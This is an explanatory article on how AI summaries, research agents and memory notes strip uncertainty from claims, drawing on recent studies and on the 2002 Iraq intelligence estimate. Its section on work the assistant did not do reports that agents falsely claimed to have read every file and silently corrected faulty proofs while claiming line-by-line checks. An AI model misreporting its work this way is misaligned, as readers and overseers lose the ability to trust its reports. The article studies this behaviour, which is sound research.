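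The two studies had conflicting results on randomness in the model's choice of words. In one, summaries with the least randomness had 76 percent lower odds of a broad conclusion, but Belem and colleagues found that removing randomness increased certainty distortion. The models and measures differed, so a user probably shouldn't rely on raising or lowering randomness to prevent either problem.

### How serious the broader claims are

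Grawitch, in *AI Overgeneralizes Science*, objects that the study measures departures from the wording of abstracts and doesn't show that summaries exaggerate. Readers expect a summary to explain what a finding means, and scientists routinely generalise further in their discussion sections than in their abstracts. Some of the changes in the study look harmless. One abstract reported that weight-loss surgery "was associated" with a lower incidence of certain cancers among adults with obesity, and DeepSeek's version changed little beyond replacing "was" with "is".

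The objection is weaker for LLaMA 3.3's summary of a trial of the diabetes drug dulaglutide. The paper reported that dulaglutide, given weekly at one of two doses, controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes, but had no effect on body mass index. The summary called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for controlling blood sugar in these patients. It left out the doses, the placebo and the time limit, any of which a doctor might need before prescribing. If a paper's discussion section overgeneralized like this, readers could at least check the claim against the results in the same paper.

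Abstracts can also state results more strongly than discussion sections do. *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (2026) used a language model to compare how strongly papers stated their main result in different sections. In some fields outside the social sciences and humanities, the abstract usually came across as stronger than the discussion. The test used one model and a few journals from one publisher. If the pattern holds more widely, an assistant that can read only the abstract because of a paywall often starts from the paper's strongest statement of its result.

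All ten models in the study by Peters and Chin-Yee are out of date, and nobody seems to have formally repeated the test on their successors. Grawitch tried the three prompts on the study itself, using ChatGPT 5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The broad claims did not reliably appear, but one article is too little to show that the problem has gone.

In *Generics in science communication*, a follow-up study, Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026) asked 432 people, ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 to rate research conclusions worded as generic statements, in the past tense, or with a hedge. Laypeople rated generic statements as more credible and more widely applicable than most scientists did, and the models rated them higher still. The study didn't ask the models for summaries, but the researchers think the ratings may help explain why generic statements are so common in models' summaries. But the ratings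 could equally mean that models can detect how broad a generic statement is, in which case they should be able to avoid making one.

Other work suggests that summaries remain unreliable. In *Faithful by Design* (2026), one annotator scored 51 summaries of clinical trials from 1 to 3 on six kinds of faithfulness. Unsupported claims were the biggest problem, with a mean score of 1.55. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) found that people's summaries were still more informative and more faithful than models' when assessors judged these qualities separately from fluency.

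### Summaries of a slanted source

An assistant can also summarise an overstated source faithfully and pass the overstatement on. *Caught in the Web of Words* (Yun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studied this with abstracts of 30 cancer trials in which the treatment had shown no significant benefit on the main measure. The abstracts presented the results favourably anyway, a practice known as spin. One concluded that a treatment was "at least as effective" as its comparator. For an earlier study, other researchers had written a neutral version of each abstract, and their version of this one concluded that the treatment was "not more effective".

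The 22 models, all now old, rated each treatment's benefit from 0 to 10. Spin had raised human experts' ratings by 0.71 points, and it raised every model's rating by more. The models then wrote plain-language summaries of the abstracts with and without spin. Three model judges rated the treatments 2.5 to 4.3 points more beneficial, on average, when they read summaries of the abstracts with spin.

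Many of the same models could recognise spin when the researchers asked about it directly. Claude 3.5 Sonnet classified 97 percent of the abstracts correctly, although the average across models was 67 percent and guessing would have given 50. So a model that can identify a slant on request may still reproduce it in a summary. The same could happen when an employee pastes in a supplier's brochure and asks for the key points.

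### Summaries from memory

People also ask assistants about the state of the evidence without supplying a document. *Communication of uncertainties about recent cancer drugs in large language models* (Cherla, Naci and colleagues, 2025) tested this with ten expensive cancer drugs that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had recently approved. FDA reviewers had recorded 38 uncertainties about the drugs' trials. For nine of the ten drugs, they doubted how far the results would apply to other patients.

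The researchers asked four models how well each drug worked. GPT-4's answers included four of the 38 uncertainties, Gemini 1.5 Pro's and Llama 3.1's three each, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's two. When the researchers asked whether anything was uncertain about how well each drug worked, the models' answers still included only five to eight.

Most of the models gave much the same vague caveats for every drug. These caveats make an answer sound careful, but they don't help a hospital committee decide which drug needs a closer look. Counting hedges wouldn't reveal the problem, because the answers may contain plenty of them.

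The models weren't given the FDA's reviews, so the test doesn't show that they would drop these uncertainties from a summary of those reviews. The models are also several generations old. An assistant that searches the web might do better if it found the reviews and read beyond the approval announcement.

### Many sources and one conclusion

A briefing based on several sources can leave out their disagreements as well as their limits. Suppose the employee gives an assistant five documents about whether callbacks reduce complaints.

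| Source | What it reports | Bearing on the question |
|---|---|---|
| Ashby evaluation | Complaints fell by 15 percent, but two staff joined at the same time | Weakly for |
| Supplier's case study | Complaints fell by a third at a site the supplier chose | Weakly for |
| Staff survey at another council | Most staff believe that complaints fell | Weakly for |
| Year-long comparison of 12 offices | Offices with callbacks had as many complaints as those without | Against |
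| Housing office review | Complaints rose, mainly from older callers who missed callbacks | Against |

The assistant writes, "Evidence from several organisations shows that callbacks reduce complaints", and cites all five documents. This leaves out that the only study comparing offices with and without callbacks found no difference. The sentence may still seem fair because three of the five documents support it. A more accurate version would be, "Three weak reports suggest that callbacks reduce complaints, but a comparison of 12 offices found no difference, and complaints rose at one office where older callers missed their callbacks."

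Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026), in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, call this smoothing. By their definition, a smoothed claim draws a conclusion from a body of evidence and has support from some of it, but is stronger or broader than the evidence as a whole warrants. An ordinary citation check can easily miss smoothing because it tests whether a source supports the claim, and here three sources do.

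Their method for measuring smoothing, SMOOTH-SCORE, uses language models at each of five steps:

1. Extract the report's main conclusions, along with any hedges or conditions attached to them.
2. Search every cited document for evidence that supports each conclusion, then search again for evidence that contradicts or limits it.
3. Identify the separate aspects of the conclusion that the evidence bears on. For callbacks, these might be the effect on complaints, other possible causes and the experience of older callers.
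4. Sort the evidence by aspect, so that the fall at Ashby sits next to the comparison of 12 offices.
5. Have a model judge score the conclusion against the sorted evidence.

The score depends on the smallest change that would make the claim faithful. A claim scores 1 if it needs no change, 2 if it needs only a caveat, and 3 if its scope, strength or comparison must change. It scores 4 if it must be made much narrower or present the evidence as mixed, and 5 if its main point must be removed. The callback sentence would probably score 4.

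Sorting by aspect stops the judge from simply counting sources for and against, which would favour callbacks three to two. But the method examines only the documents a report cites. If the assistant had read all five but cited only the three favourable ones, the other two would not affect the score.

Singha Roy and colleagues tested seven systems on 125 questions from four datasets, choosing questions that require combining many sources. The table covers the largest dataset, which has 65 questions. QUEST and DR Tulu are publicly available systems that search for sources and write reports by themselves.

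| System | Claims scoring 3 or more | Claims scoring 4 or 5 | Average documents per report |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.4% | 2.3% | 9.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 28.9% | 3.2% | 8.6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 51.5% | 3.6% | 18.8 |
| QUEST | 55.2% | 11.6% | 9.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 59.5% | 6.2% | 21.6 |
| DR Tulu | 61.3% | 7.1% | 17.4 |
| Gemini Deep Research | 93.4% | 35.3% | 39.2 |

At least 22 percent of each system's claims scored 3 or more on every dataset. Systems that cited more documents tended to smooth more, but among reports from the same system, those that cited more documents were hardly more smoothed. Gemini's poor result may therefore be due more to how it writes than to how much material it has to combine.

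Some claims combined findings that nobody had tested together. One report stated that three techniques for making a model cheaper to run would jointly prevent delays, although the sources had examined each one separately. Other claims presented partial progress as a complete solution, such as the claim that a method "fundamentally resolves" a problem that, according to the sources, it only reduces. Smoothing was more pronounced when the question was which of two approaches was more promising, because this presupposes that one is ahead. An employee who asks for reasons to adopt callbacks similarly presupposes that they are worth adopting.

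### How far to trust the smoothing scores

To check the judge, two of the researchers scored 73 claims without knowing which system had written them. They gave the same score to 58 percent of the claims and were within one point of each other on 96 percent. The judge agreed with one of them nearly as often, at 56 and 93 percent. But this annotator gave a score of 3 or more to only 62 percent of the claims that the judge had scored that high, so the percentages in the table may be too high. The order of the systems is more reliable, because the annotator and three different model judges ranked the three systems in this sample the same way.

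The evidence the method gathers also seems useful. When the researchers had Luna and Sonnet 5 revise their reports with it, scores on expert-written rubrics rose by 4.4 and 12 percentage points, respectively. Revising without new material raised scores by about one point or less.

### Citing pages without reading them

Assistants apparently drop some qualifications because they never see them. On the 65 questions, GPT-5.6 Luna opened only 19 percent of the pages it cited, and Claude Sonnet 5 opened 2 percent. For the rest, they relied on extracts from their search tools, which for Luna were typically about 585 characters long. In about two-thirds of its reports, each system opened none of the pages it cited.

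Singha Roy and colleagues then had both models write reports again with the full text of the cited documents, instructions to match each claim to the evidence, or both. The share of Luna's claims scoring 3 or more fell from 29 percent to 26 percent with the instructions alone, 23 percent with the documents alone and 12 percent with both. Sonnet 5's share fell from 61 percent to 44 percent with the instructions alone, 51 percent with the documents alone and 25 percent with both.

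This makes sense, because an instruction to respect the evidence can't restore a limitation the model hasn't read, and a model that has read the limitation may still leave it out. The improved reports were 30 to 40 percent longer, but they didn't become useless lists of caveats. One original report, on how AI systems can keep old knowledge while learning new tasks, said protection should be "soft and probabilistic, not permanently frozen". The revised report still recommended protecting old knowledge but listed freezing as one of several workable methods, as the sources did.

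### Work that the assistant did not do

Readers also rely on a document's description of the work behind it. A director who reads that a briefing is "based on a review of all 40 site reports" has a reason to trust it, but can't tell from the briefing whether the assistant opened every report. The user who supplied the files may not know either.

In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) compared agents' final reports with complete records of their actions. They gave 12 models five review tasks, each ending in a one-page brief. One task was to plan a software team's next round of work from 519 documents, and another was to decide whether a payments service was ready for release. Every set of files was small enough for the main commercial models to take in at once, so lack of capacity doesn't explain why those models skipped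 files.

The researchers counted a file as read if the agent had seen even one line that appeared in no other file. By this lenient standard, agents still left at least one required file unread in 67.9 percent of 1,140 runs. In the final reports from those runs, agents falsely claimed full coverage in 52.8 percent of cases and didn't mention the gap in another 27.5 percent. They disclosed it in only 19.6 percent, even though they had been prompted to explain how they scoped their reviews.

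The models misled in different ways. Claude Opus 5 falsely claimed full coverage in 59 percent of its incomplete reviews, but never left the gap unmentioned in the rest. Grok-4.6 falsely claimed full coverage in about 10 percent and left the gap unmentioned in 66 percent. GPT-5.6 Luna did one or the other in 96 percent. Selective reading can be sensible, particularly with hundreds of files, but the reader needs to know about it. "I read 60 of the 210 backlog files, chosen by keyword" would have counted as honest.

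The gaps mattered because the researchers had planted serious defects in the files, including a backup job that reported success while failing. Reports that falsely claimed full coverage missed 58.2 percent of the defects, compared with 32.4 percent for runs in which the agent had opened every file. Reports that disclosed a gap missed more, 76.8 percent, but their readers had a reason to look further. A manager who reads that the agent checked everything will probably assume there are no defects beyond those reported.

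Agents can often delegate parts of their work to other agents, known as subagents. In a separate experiment with six models, the researchers either required or prohibited delegation. Requiring it reduced the number of incomplete reviews from 342 to 195 out of 600. But agents were less likely to disclose the gaps that remained, and the share of incomplete reviews that misled the reader rose from 80.7 to 93.8 percent. Overall, misleading reports still fell from 46 percent of all runs to about 31 percent.

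These rates don't apply to every task. Smyth and colleagues designed the tasks to be demanding, partly because simpler sets of files didn't reliably produce the behaviour. They refined the tasks mainly by testing Claude Opus, which may have made that model's results worse. Someone who asks for a summary of three short memos should expect far fewer unread files. A long review for an audit or a procurement decision is closer to what the study tested.

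Opening a file doesn't guarantee that the agent checked it, either. In one task, agents had to decide whether a collection of mathematical proofs was ready for approval. When the researchers gave a model a single file containing a faulty proof, it sometimes approved the proof and wrote a report that described the faulty step in corrected form, without mentioning the change. Some of these reports also stated that the model had checked the argument line by line. A reader would find a valid argument in the report and have little reason to open the original file.

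## How a doubtful remark becomes a recorded fact through stored notes

A reader who doubts a summary can usually open the original. This may be impossible when an assistant has worked on something for several days, because it may have drafted the document from its own short notes. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once (its context window), and a new conversation normally starts without the earlier ones. Many assistants therefore save notes to a memory and read them back later.

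Anthropic's *Memory tool*, a guide for developers, describes how Claude keeps a folder of files, which it checks before starting a task and adds to as it works. An automatic instruction reads "ASSUME INTERRUPTION", because Claude could lose anything it hasn't recorded. When a conversation nears the limit of the context window, a separate feature can replace the older parts with a summary. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) introduced "dreaming", a scheduled process that reviews past sessions and reorganises the stored memories. At each of these steps a model may shorten or reword a claim, often without anyone reading the result.

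### One remark and three rewrites

Suppose the council employee spends three weeks preparing a memo on whether to keep the firm that supplies the callback system. Early on, the employee tells the assistant that "someone in finance thought the contract might have lapsed".

| Stage | Text | What has changed |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation, 3 March | "Someone in finance thought the contract might have lapsed" | Nothing yet |
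| Assistant's note, 3 March | "Finance: callback contract may have lapsed" | One unnamed person has become a department, and the note has no date. |
| Compressed memory, 10 March | "Callback contract lapsed" | The attribution and the doubt are gone. |
| Memo, 24 March | "As the callback contract has lapsed, the council must run a new tender." | The claim now supports a decision. |

Each rewrite looks reasonable at the time. The assistant writes the note on the same day as the remark, so a date seems unnecessary. But if finance looked up the contract on 5 March and found it was still in force, only the date would show that the remark came before the check. A week later, the assistant has to fit dozens of notes into a few lines, and "may have" looks like the easiest phrase to cut.

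When the assistant writes the memo, its only source is the compressed memory, which already states the doubtful remark as fact. An instruction to keep the source's degree of certainty therefore wouldn't help. Comparing the memo with that memory would give a δ close to zero, and the inflation would show up only if the memo were compared with the conversation of 3 March.

### Why the note alone can't restore the doubt

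"Callback contract lapsed" could have come from a formal notice, a search of the contract register or a passing remark. The assistant sees the same three words in each case, so even a very capable model can't tell which it was. Liu and Zhao (2026), in *Memory Is a Derivation*, prove a version of this for automated checkers. If two claims differ only in something the record omits, a checker that sees only the record must give them the same score. The assistant could hedge every claim in memory, but that would also weaken the claims that somebody had checked.

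Losing the basis for a claim also makes the claim hard to correct. Kwon (2026), in *Reclaim Evaluation*, gave models shopping problems such as seven notebooks at $4 and nine pens at $2. A planted error put the pens at $27, making the total $55 instead of $46. In a new session, the model received a short note from the first session and a message that the pens figure was wrong. If the note contained only the wrong figures, neither of the two main models ever recovered the right total. If it contained the prices and quantities, they recovered it in 99 to 100 percent of cases.

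A note with a wrong conclusion could be worse than an empty one. Llama 3.1 8B and Grok 4.3 always declined to answer when the note was empty, but when it contained the wrong total, they gave a wrong answer in 17 and 57 percent of cases respectively. Four models from OpenAI and Anthropic declined in both situations. When Kwon made them fill in a number, with no option to decline, they entered the wrong total from the note in 72 to 100 percent of cases. Official forms often have compulsory fields like this. A model that would question the lapsed contract in a paragraph might still enter "lapsed" under "Contract status" if the form has no option for "not confirmed".

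Some newer memory designs keep the original evidence. *Eywa* (2026) stores it unchanged beside the facts that a model extracts from it, and *Agent Zero Memory* (2026) records each claim's origin, evidence and degree of belief. *Mitigating Provenance-Role Collapse in Long-Term Agents via Typed Memory Representation* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that stores word-for-word passages separately from claims and requires every claim to point to at least one passage. On a test of long conversations, the system scored 32.3 out of 100 for resolving contradictions, which is still poor but better than the 20.6 scored by the best of five alternatives. The test graded answers to questions, so it doesn't show whether a doubt in the stored passage would reach a memo.

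A note's link to its source can also be incomplete. Liu and Zhao examined 400 memory entries from two collections of long conversations. The cited passages didn't fully support 42.5 percent of the entries in one collection and 51 percent in the other. For about 60 percent of these entries, the missing support was elsewhere in the conversation. A reviewer who checked only the cited passages would have rejected many entries that the full conversation supported.

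### Where the loss occurs

About a fifth of the entries that Liu and Zhao examined still lacked support after the wider search. In one conversation, a woman hoped to start a sports academy, but the stored memory recorded her as "actively building" it. In another, a man was learning about car body modifications, but the memory recorded that he had made them. Neither original sentence contains a hedge such as "may" or "probably", so a search for lost hedges would miss both changes.

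Further rewriting seems to make this worse. In the first round of memory writing, 12 to 16 percent of entries, depending on the model, changed whether an event was planned, uncertain or complete. By the fourth round, the figure was 78 to 93 percent. The kinds of entries also changed between rounds, so rewriting may not explain the whole increase. Still, the increase fits the results for repeated paraphrasing, in which "could be" turned into "are" over several versions.

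The type of source also matters. In *FACTWASH*, Kwon (2026) uses the title term for a rewrite that keeps a claim but removes who made it, how sure they were or when it applied. Kwon took entries that would mislead a later reader and sorted them by what had gone wrong.

| Source | Misleading entries | Lost a hedge, attribution, negation or limit of scope | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations containing hearsay | 20 | 11 | 55% |
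| Business email | 29 | 2 | 7% |

These percentages are shares of the entries already judged misleading, so 55 percent is not the share of all stored hearsay that lost its doubt. Kwon also constructed the conversations to contain hearsay, so the figure is probably higher than it would be for ordinary office talk. The business emails came from the archive of the energy company Enron.

Memories of email also contained errors that the low figure doesn't count. The other 27 misleading entries contained claims that were wrong or that the model had inferred. One email asked Lynn and Steve whether the logistics team could build a report, and the model recorded that Lynn works with Steve in logistics. A council whose assistant reads mostly email may therefore need to worry more about invented facts than about lost hedges.

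Kwon labelled all the entries alone. In a second, blind pass over 40 of the email entries, Kwon gave 28 the same label as before. The difference between the two sources is probably too large to be due to inconsistent labelling, but the exact percentages are uncertain.

Kwon also ran mem0, a widely available memory product, on ten hedged remarks. It stored eight, and an automated check flagged five of these. One remark, which began "Rumor has it", was that a woman named Alice now had administrator access. In the stored version, Alice "was promoted to admin around late July or early August 2026". The original contained no date, and the invented one makes the rumour look copied from a personnel record.

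### How the instruction for taking notes changes later decisions

Models often write memories under instructions that favour firm statements. *Manufactured Confidence* (Kwon, 2026) compared two such instructions. The ordinary one asks for "durable facts" as "short standalone statements" that a later agent can rely on. A model following it must either leave out a rumour or present it as a fact. The alternative adds a requirement to keep any sign that a claim was hedged, casual, attributed or unverified, and to "never upgrade a tentative claim into a settled fact".

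To test whether the difference mattered, Kwon gave the notes to an agent that controlled access to files and systems. The agent could grant a request, deny it, or escalate it if it couldn't reliably tell what access the person had. When the notes were based on hedged hearsay, the alternative instruction reduced wrongly granted requests from 45 to 10 percent and raised escalations from 35 to 70 percent. When the original statements were confident and came from an authoritative source, the notes stayed confident and the agent made no wrong grants or needless escalations. So the instruction didn't make every note vague, though the model still removed some hedges.

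A remark can also be true when someone makes it and false by the time an assistant uses it. Kwon wrote conversations that mentioned Alice's promotion to administrator early on, then moved to other subjects. By the time the agent received the requests, she no longer had that access. When the conversation included the correction, mem0 and a similar product, LangMem, both updated their memories, and the agent wrongly granted no requests. When the correction happened elsewhere, both products kept the promotion as a plain fact, and the agent wrongly granted 11 of 16 requests using mem0's notes and 12 of 16 using LangMem's. The callback contract could go wrong in the same way if finance confirmed its status in an email that the assistant never saw.

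In another test, Kwon put the false claim about Alice directly into the agent's memory in different wordings. The table shows how often agents built on five models wrongly granted a request.

| Wording in memory | Wrongly granted, lowest to highest of five models |
|---|---|
| "Alice's clearance is admin" | 81% |
| The same claim, attributed to a user | 47–81% |
| "Alice is reportedly an admin" | 68–81% |
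| "Alice is probably an admin" | 0–40% |
| "Rumor has it Alice is an admin" | 0–40% |
| Recorded but never verified | 0–1% |

The 81 percent figure depends on the mix of requests in the test, so the comparison between rows matters more. For most of the models, attributing the claim to a user or to an official system of record made almost no difference. Attribution is still worth keeping in a memo, because a director who reads "someone in finance thought" can call finance. But these agents had nobody to ask and judged the claim mainly by how confidently it was worded.

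The word "reportedly" had little or no effect on any of the models. Some ignored it. Claude Sonnet pointed out the lack of verification in 18 of the 19 cases that Kwon examined, but granted the request anyway. An assistant could therefore preserve the word and still pass the claim to another model that treats it as settled.

Kwon repeated the test with an agent that approved spending, and gave it a figure for the remaining budget that was too high. Adding "probably" to the figure had no effect on two of the five models. Stating that nobody had reconciled the figure reduced wrong approvals from 38 percent to between 0 and 5 percent on all five. In a separate test, though, a similar warning in brackets after a plain budget figure made no difference to GPT-4o mini. Kwon argues that a model can easily ignore a label attached to a confident claim, so the claim itself should be tentative.

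The access agent did better when it had a reliable source to check than when it was only told to distrust its memory. With the warning alone, it escalated every request, even when the memory was correct. When it could also consult a reliable staff directory, three models made no wrong grants and no needless escalations. For the contract, this would mean checking the register before writing the memo, which would be more useful than any wording of the rumour.

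### Labels compared with brackets

Even a note that contains the doubt may lose it when a model compresses the memory. Kwon (2026), in *Explicit, Not Longer*, tested whether the form of the note makes a difference. The idea was that a model shortening text may treat a hedge in a sentence as mere phrasing, but treat the same hedge in a labelled field as content. In Kwon's format, the remark about the contract would look roughly like this:

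- Claim: The callback contract has lapsed
- Source: someone in finance
- Certainty: unconfirmed
- As of: 3 March

Kwon compares this to languages whose grammar requires speakers to mark whether they saw something, inferred it or heard it from someone else. English doesn't require this information, so a model can easily delete it.

Kwon wrote 60 claims about subjects such as office projects, medicine, news and scheduling. Each claim had two versions, one with labelled fields for source and certainty and one with the same information in brackets after the claim. One medical claim was that a patient is allergic to penicillin. The patient's adult son had reported the allergy, and nobody had confirmed it against records.

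A model received each version among seven routine notes, such as the new time of a weekly meeting, and had to compress all eight into 25 words or, in a harder condition, 12. With three repeats in each condition, each model produced 360 compressed memories per version. The same model then received only the compressed memory and the claim to look for, and classified the claim as stated as fact, stated with a qualification, or omitted.

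| | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Doubt survived in labelled version | 30.3% | 56.1% |
| Doubt survived in bracketed version | 14.4% | 40.8% |
| Claims for which labels did better | 37 | 30 |
| Claims for which brackets did better | 2 | 8 |
| Ties | 21 | 22 |

The advantage was about 15 percentage points on both models. But even with labels, Haiku lost the doubt in about 70 percent of cases, either by stating the claim as fact or by dropping it. A dropped claim can't mislead the director, though the memo may then lack something it needed. With a 25-word limit, Haiku stored 28 percent of the bracketed claims as plain fact and dropped 52 percent. For the labelled claims, the figures were 11 and 45 percent.

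Kwon had written most of the claims after an earlier set gave disappointing results, and might have picked wordings that favoured labels. So Kwon wrote 60 more and published a prediction before testing them on Haiku. Doubt remained in 28.6 percent of the labelled versions and 13.1 percent of the bracketed ones, almost the same difference as before. Labels did better for 38 claims and brackets for one.

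### Why longer notes didn't help

The labelled versions were slightly longer, so extra length might have protected them. To test this, Kwon added "Filed with the rest" to the bracketed versions, which made them longer than the labelled ones without adding anything about certainty. The padding didn't improve survival on either model. On Sonnet it seemed to reduce survival by 10.3 points, but a word-list check that used no model suggested the opposite, so Kwon claims only that padding doesn't help.

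Further variations tested the effect of labels separately from layout and wording. Adding labels to text already on separate lines raised survival by 9.7 points on Haiku and 12.8 on Sonnet. Moving the information out of brackets gave a clear gain only on Sonnet. Rewriting it as full sentences then added 12.5 points on Haiku but almost nothing on Sonnet. Testing only Haiku would therefore have suggested a different explanation for why labels work than testing only Sonnet.

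Kwon found no clear difference between the labelled form and full sentences such as "This came from someone in finance. It is unconfirmed," but the test wasn't precise enough to show that they work equally well. Still, an assistant that keeps its notes in prose could probably get much of the benefit by giving the doubt its own sentence.

### When the sources disagree

Labels did worst when sources conflicted. For one claim, about which office owned a client relationship, sales named Helsinki and the account plan listed Berlin. Both had to fit in one "Source" field, with the certainty marked "contested". Three of the six claims where labels did worst involved such conflicts. Across all seven claims with conflicting sources, labels still helped somewhat on Haiku but made almost no difference on Sonnet.

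Suppose finance thinks the callback contract has lapsed but procurement has a renewal letter. The employee needs a note that records both accounts, who gave each one, and when. Kwon suggests a form with room for more than one source but hasn't tested it. Until someone does, two separate entries that refer to each other may be safer than a single field that summarizes the disagreement.

### The withdrawn findings and the limits of the evidence

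Kwon lists nine conclusions that earlier drafts made and later drafts withdrew. Two came from an initial test with only ten claims, all about office projects. In that test, labels had an advantage of just 3.7 points on both Haiku and Sonnet, which could have been chance. Kwon concluded that the effect disappeared under stricter analysis and that it depended on the model family. Neither conclusion held up in a test with 60 claims, where the advantage of labels on Sonnet rose to 15.3 points.

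Three of the other withdrawn claims had each been the paper's headline at some point:

- Labels don't explain the benefit.
- The grammar of the sentence explains it.
- Labels help most when the model doing the compression is weakest.

Kwon also withdrew claims that models drop longer records more often, that the advantage of labels grows steadily as space shrinks, and that a hand check had shown the main estimate to be cautious. The last claim withdrawn was that automated checks would keep retracted statements out of the paper. The checks had missed all six contradictions Kwon later found by reading it.

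A programming error also affected the early results. It discarded 6 percent of the verdicts, mostly from memories that clearly preserved the doubt, and inflated one estimate of the advantage from 4.0 to 9.3 points. Reporting all this makes the remaining result more credible, especially since the second set of claims confirmed it, and shows how much the answer can depend on which claims a researcher happens to write.

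Kwon, an independent researcher working alone, wrote every claim and did the only human check, agreeing with the model's verdict on 43 of the 50 memories checked. Both models come from Anthropic, so nobody knows whether the result holds for other companies' models. The claims were also synthetic, whereas an assistant in an office would have to detect the doubt in a conversation and fill in the fields itself, and it might label a rumour as confirmed.

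The compression was also severe, with eight notes cut to 25 words, or about three words each. The instructions in *Uni-Mem* (2026), a recent memory system, suggest 15 to 80 words for a single memory. Kwon found only a small advantage for labels when the limits were more generous, so labels may matter most when an assistant has to fit weeks of work into very little space.

The experiment also didn't test whether a model would keep the uncertainty when writing a document from the compressed memory. An assistant could store "Certainty: unconfirmed" correctly and still leave it out of the memo, much as GPT-4o mini ignored the bracketed warning about the budget.

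## What readers and institutions do with a document that has lost its doubts

A memo's claims usually spread beyond its first reader. If the director accepts that callbacks reduce complaints, the claim may go into a budget paper and then into the council's annual report, with each author citing the previous document. In *Organizations*, first published in 1958, March and Simon (1993) call this uncertainty absorption, which happens when someone draws a conclusion from evidence and passes on the conclusion without the evidence.

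### Who decides what the evidence means

Most information enters an organisation at a particular point. Salespeople hear what customers dislike, and the accounts team sees which invoices are unpaid. These people know how patchy their information is, but they have to summarise it for colleagues who can't read it all. Those colleagues can check whether the summary contradicts itself or something else they have heard. Beyond that, March and Simon argue, they mostly have to rely on their trust in the author and knowledge of the author's biases.

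This gives the first drafter a lot of power. If the employee doesn't mention that Ashby had two extra staff, nobody further up will ask whether they explain the fall in complaints. The director could reject the memo, but would have little basis for interpreting the evidence differently. March and Simon observe that people use this position to gain influence, sometimes without realising it.

The claim is hard to correct later, partly because people who read a firm sentence have no reason to go back to the notes. Other decisions also come to depend on it. Once finance has budgeted for fewer complaints and the phone team has lost two posts, withdrawing the claim means reopening both decisions. By then several documents may repeat it, and a reader who finds it in three of them may mistake them for independent sources.

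Organisations still need people to absorb uncertainty. In a factory, the sales, purchasing and production departments may each expect a different level of demand. If each plans around its own guess, the factory may end up with too many engines and too few wheels. An official forecast lets them plan for the same number, even though everyone knows it will be somewhat wrong. Employees' judgment would also be of no use to a director who had to reread every set of notes. Absorbing uncertainty becomes a problem when readers don't know that someone has made a judgment, or can't find out what it was based on.

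An AI assistant weakens the one check that March and Simon say a reader has, which is knowledge of the writer. A director who knows that an employee is cautious may take a firm sentence from them as a sign of strong evidence. But if the assistant made the sentence firm and the employee didn't notice, the director is relying on a judgment the employee never made.

### The 2002 intelligence estimate on Iraq

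In September 2002, as the US debated going to war with Iraq, several senators asked for a National Intelligence Estimate, a joint assessment by the country's intelligence agencies. The agencies finished the classified estimate in about three weeks, although estimates normally take months. Three days later, the Director of Central Intelligence published an unclassified paper with nearly the same main judgments. The paper came out one week before lawmakers were due to vote on the use of force, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2004).

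The Senate Intelligence Committee's *U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004) compared the two texts.

| Subject | Classified estimate | Public paper |
|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | "We judge that all key aspects" of the programme are active | "All key aspects" are active |
| Chemical weapons production | "We assess that Baghdad has begun renewed production" | "Baghdad has begun renewed production" |
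| Chemical stockpile | "Little specific information", but probably at least 100 metric tons and possibly 500 | "Probably has stocked a few hundred metric tons" |
| Aluminium tubes | The Department of Energy thinks they are probably not for nuclear work | "Some" specialists think they are probably for conventional weapons |
| Drones | Air Force intelligence disagrees that their main purpose is to deliver chemical or biological agents | "Most analysts" think they are probably for delivering biological agents |
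| Biological attack on the US | Iraq might attempt one if the regime feared for its survival, or possibly for revenge | Iraq could deliver the agents "potentially against the U.S. Homeland" |

The committee concluded that removing the caveats had misrepresented the agencies' judgments to a public that couldn't see the original. It found no evidence that officials had pressured analysts to change their judgments about Iraq's weapons. The writers removed "we judge" and "we assess" because of an earlier suggestion about wording. Work on the public paper had begun in May, before anyone asked for the classified estimate, and the intelligence officer in charge didn't know whose name would be on the paper. Since "we" might refer to nobody, the officer sent the analyst drafting it a "non-substantive suggestion" to avoid phrases such as "we believe". When the paper later took its main judgments from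 the classified estimate, the writers removed "we" from those too.

The officer told the committee that this was purely a matter of style, and that the heading "key judgments" showed readers they were reading assessments. An employee who asks an assistant for an impersonal, professional tone could say much the same. But an impersonal style didn't require removing the uncertainty. A 1998 public paper on the same subject used "we" only once and still kept phrases such as "the evidence strongly suggests" and "Iraq probably".

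Counting hedges would have missed some of the damage. "Probably" appears in both versions of the claim about the chemical stockpile, but the public version omits the agencies' admission that they knew little about it. In the claim about chemical production, the writers added a hedge, saying that Iraq had resumed making chemical agents, "probably including" mustard and sarin. But that hedge applies only to which agents Iraq was making, and the public version now states production itself as fact.

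The agencies had a better reason for not naming the dissenters. If Iraq learned that an American agency thought the tubes were for rockets, it would know that rockets were a believable cover story. But the public wording, in which "most" specialists disagreed with "some", made the dispute look more one-sided than it was. Of the four agencies that analysed every kind of intelligence, two thought the tubes were for a nuclear programme and two thought they probably weren't. The majority in the classified estimate also included two agencies that mainly collect intelligence. The Department of Energy, which had the government's nuclear experts, disagreed with the majority. A reader who relied on "most" and "some" would have made the same mistake as someone who counts three weak reports on callbacks against two better ones.

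The main judgments of the classified estimate had already left out some doubts. They stated flatly that Baghdad "has chemical and biological weapons". A CIA biological weapons analyst told the committee that "we assess" would have been more accurate, and that the body of the estimate contained such caveats. A State Department analyst said that many readers read only the main judgments. The committee also found that many of those judgments went beyond the underlying intelligence. So even a perfectly faithful public version would have misled people, though they would have had more reason to ask questions.

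It is hard to know how much the public wording mattered. Members of Congress could read the classified version, and many had other reasons for their votes. Other readers had little chance to check the public wording against the classified version in time. According to the National Security Archive, the White House approved the release of another version of the estimate in July 2003, four months after the invasion began. US agencies now have written standards that require analysts to explain their uncertainty.

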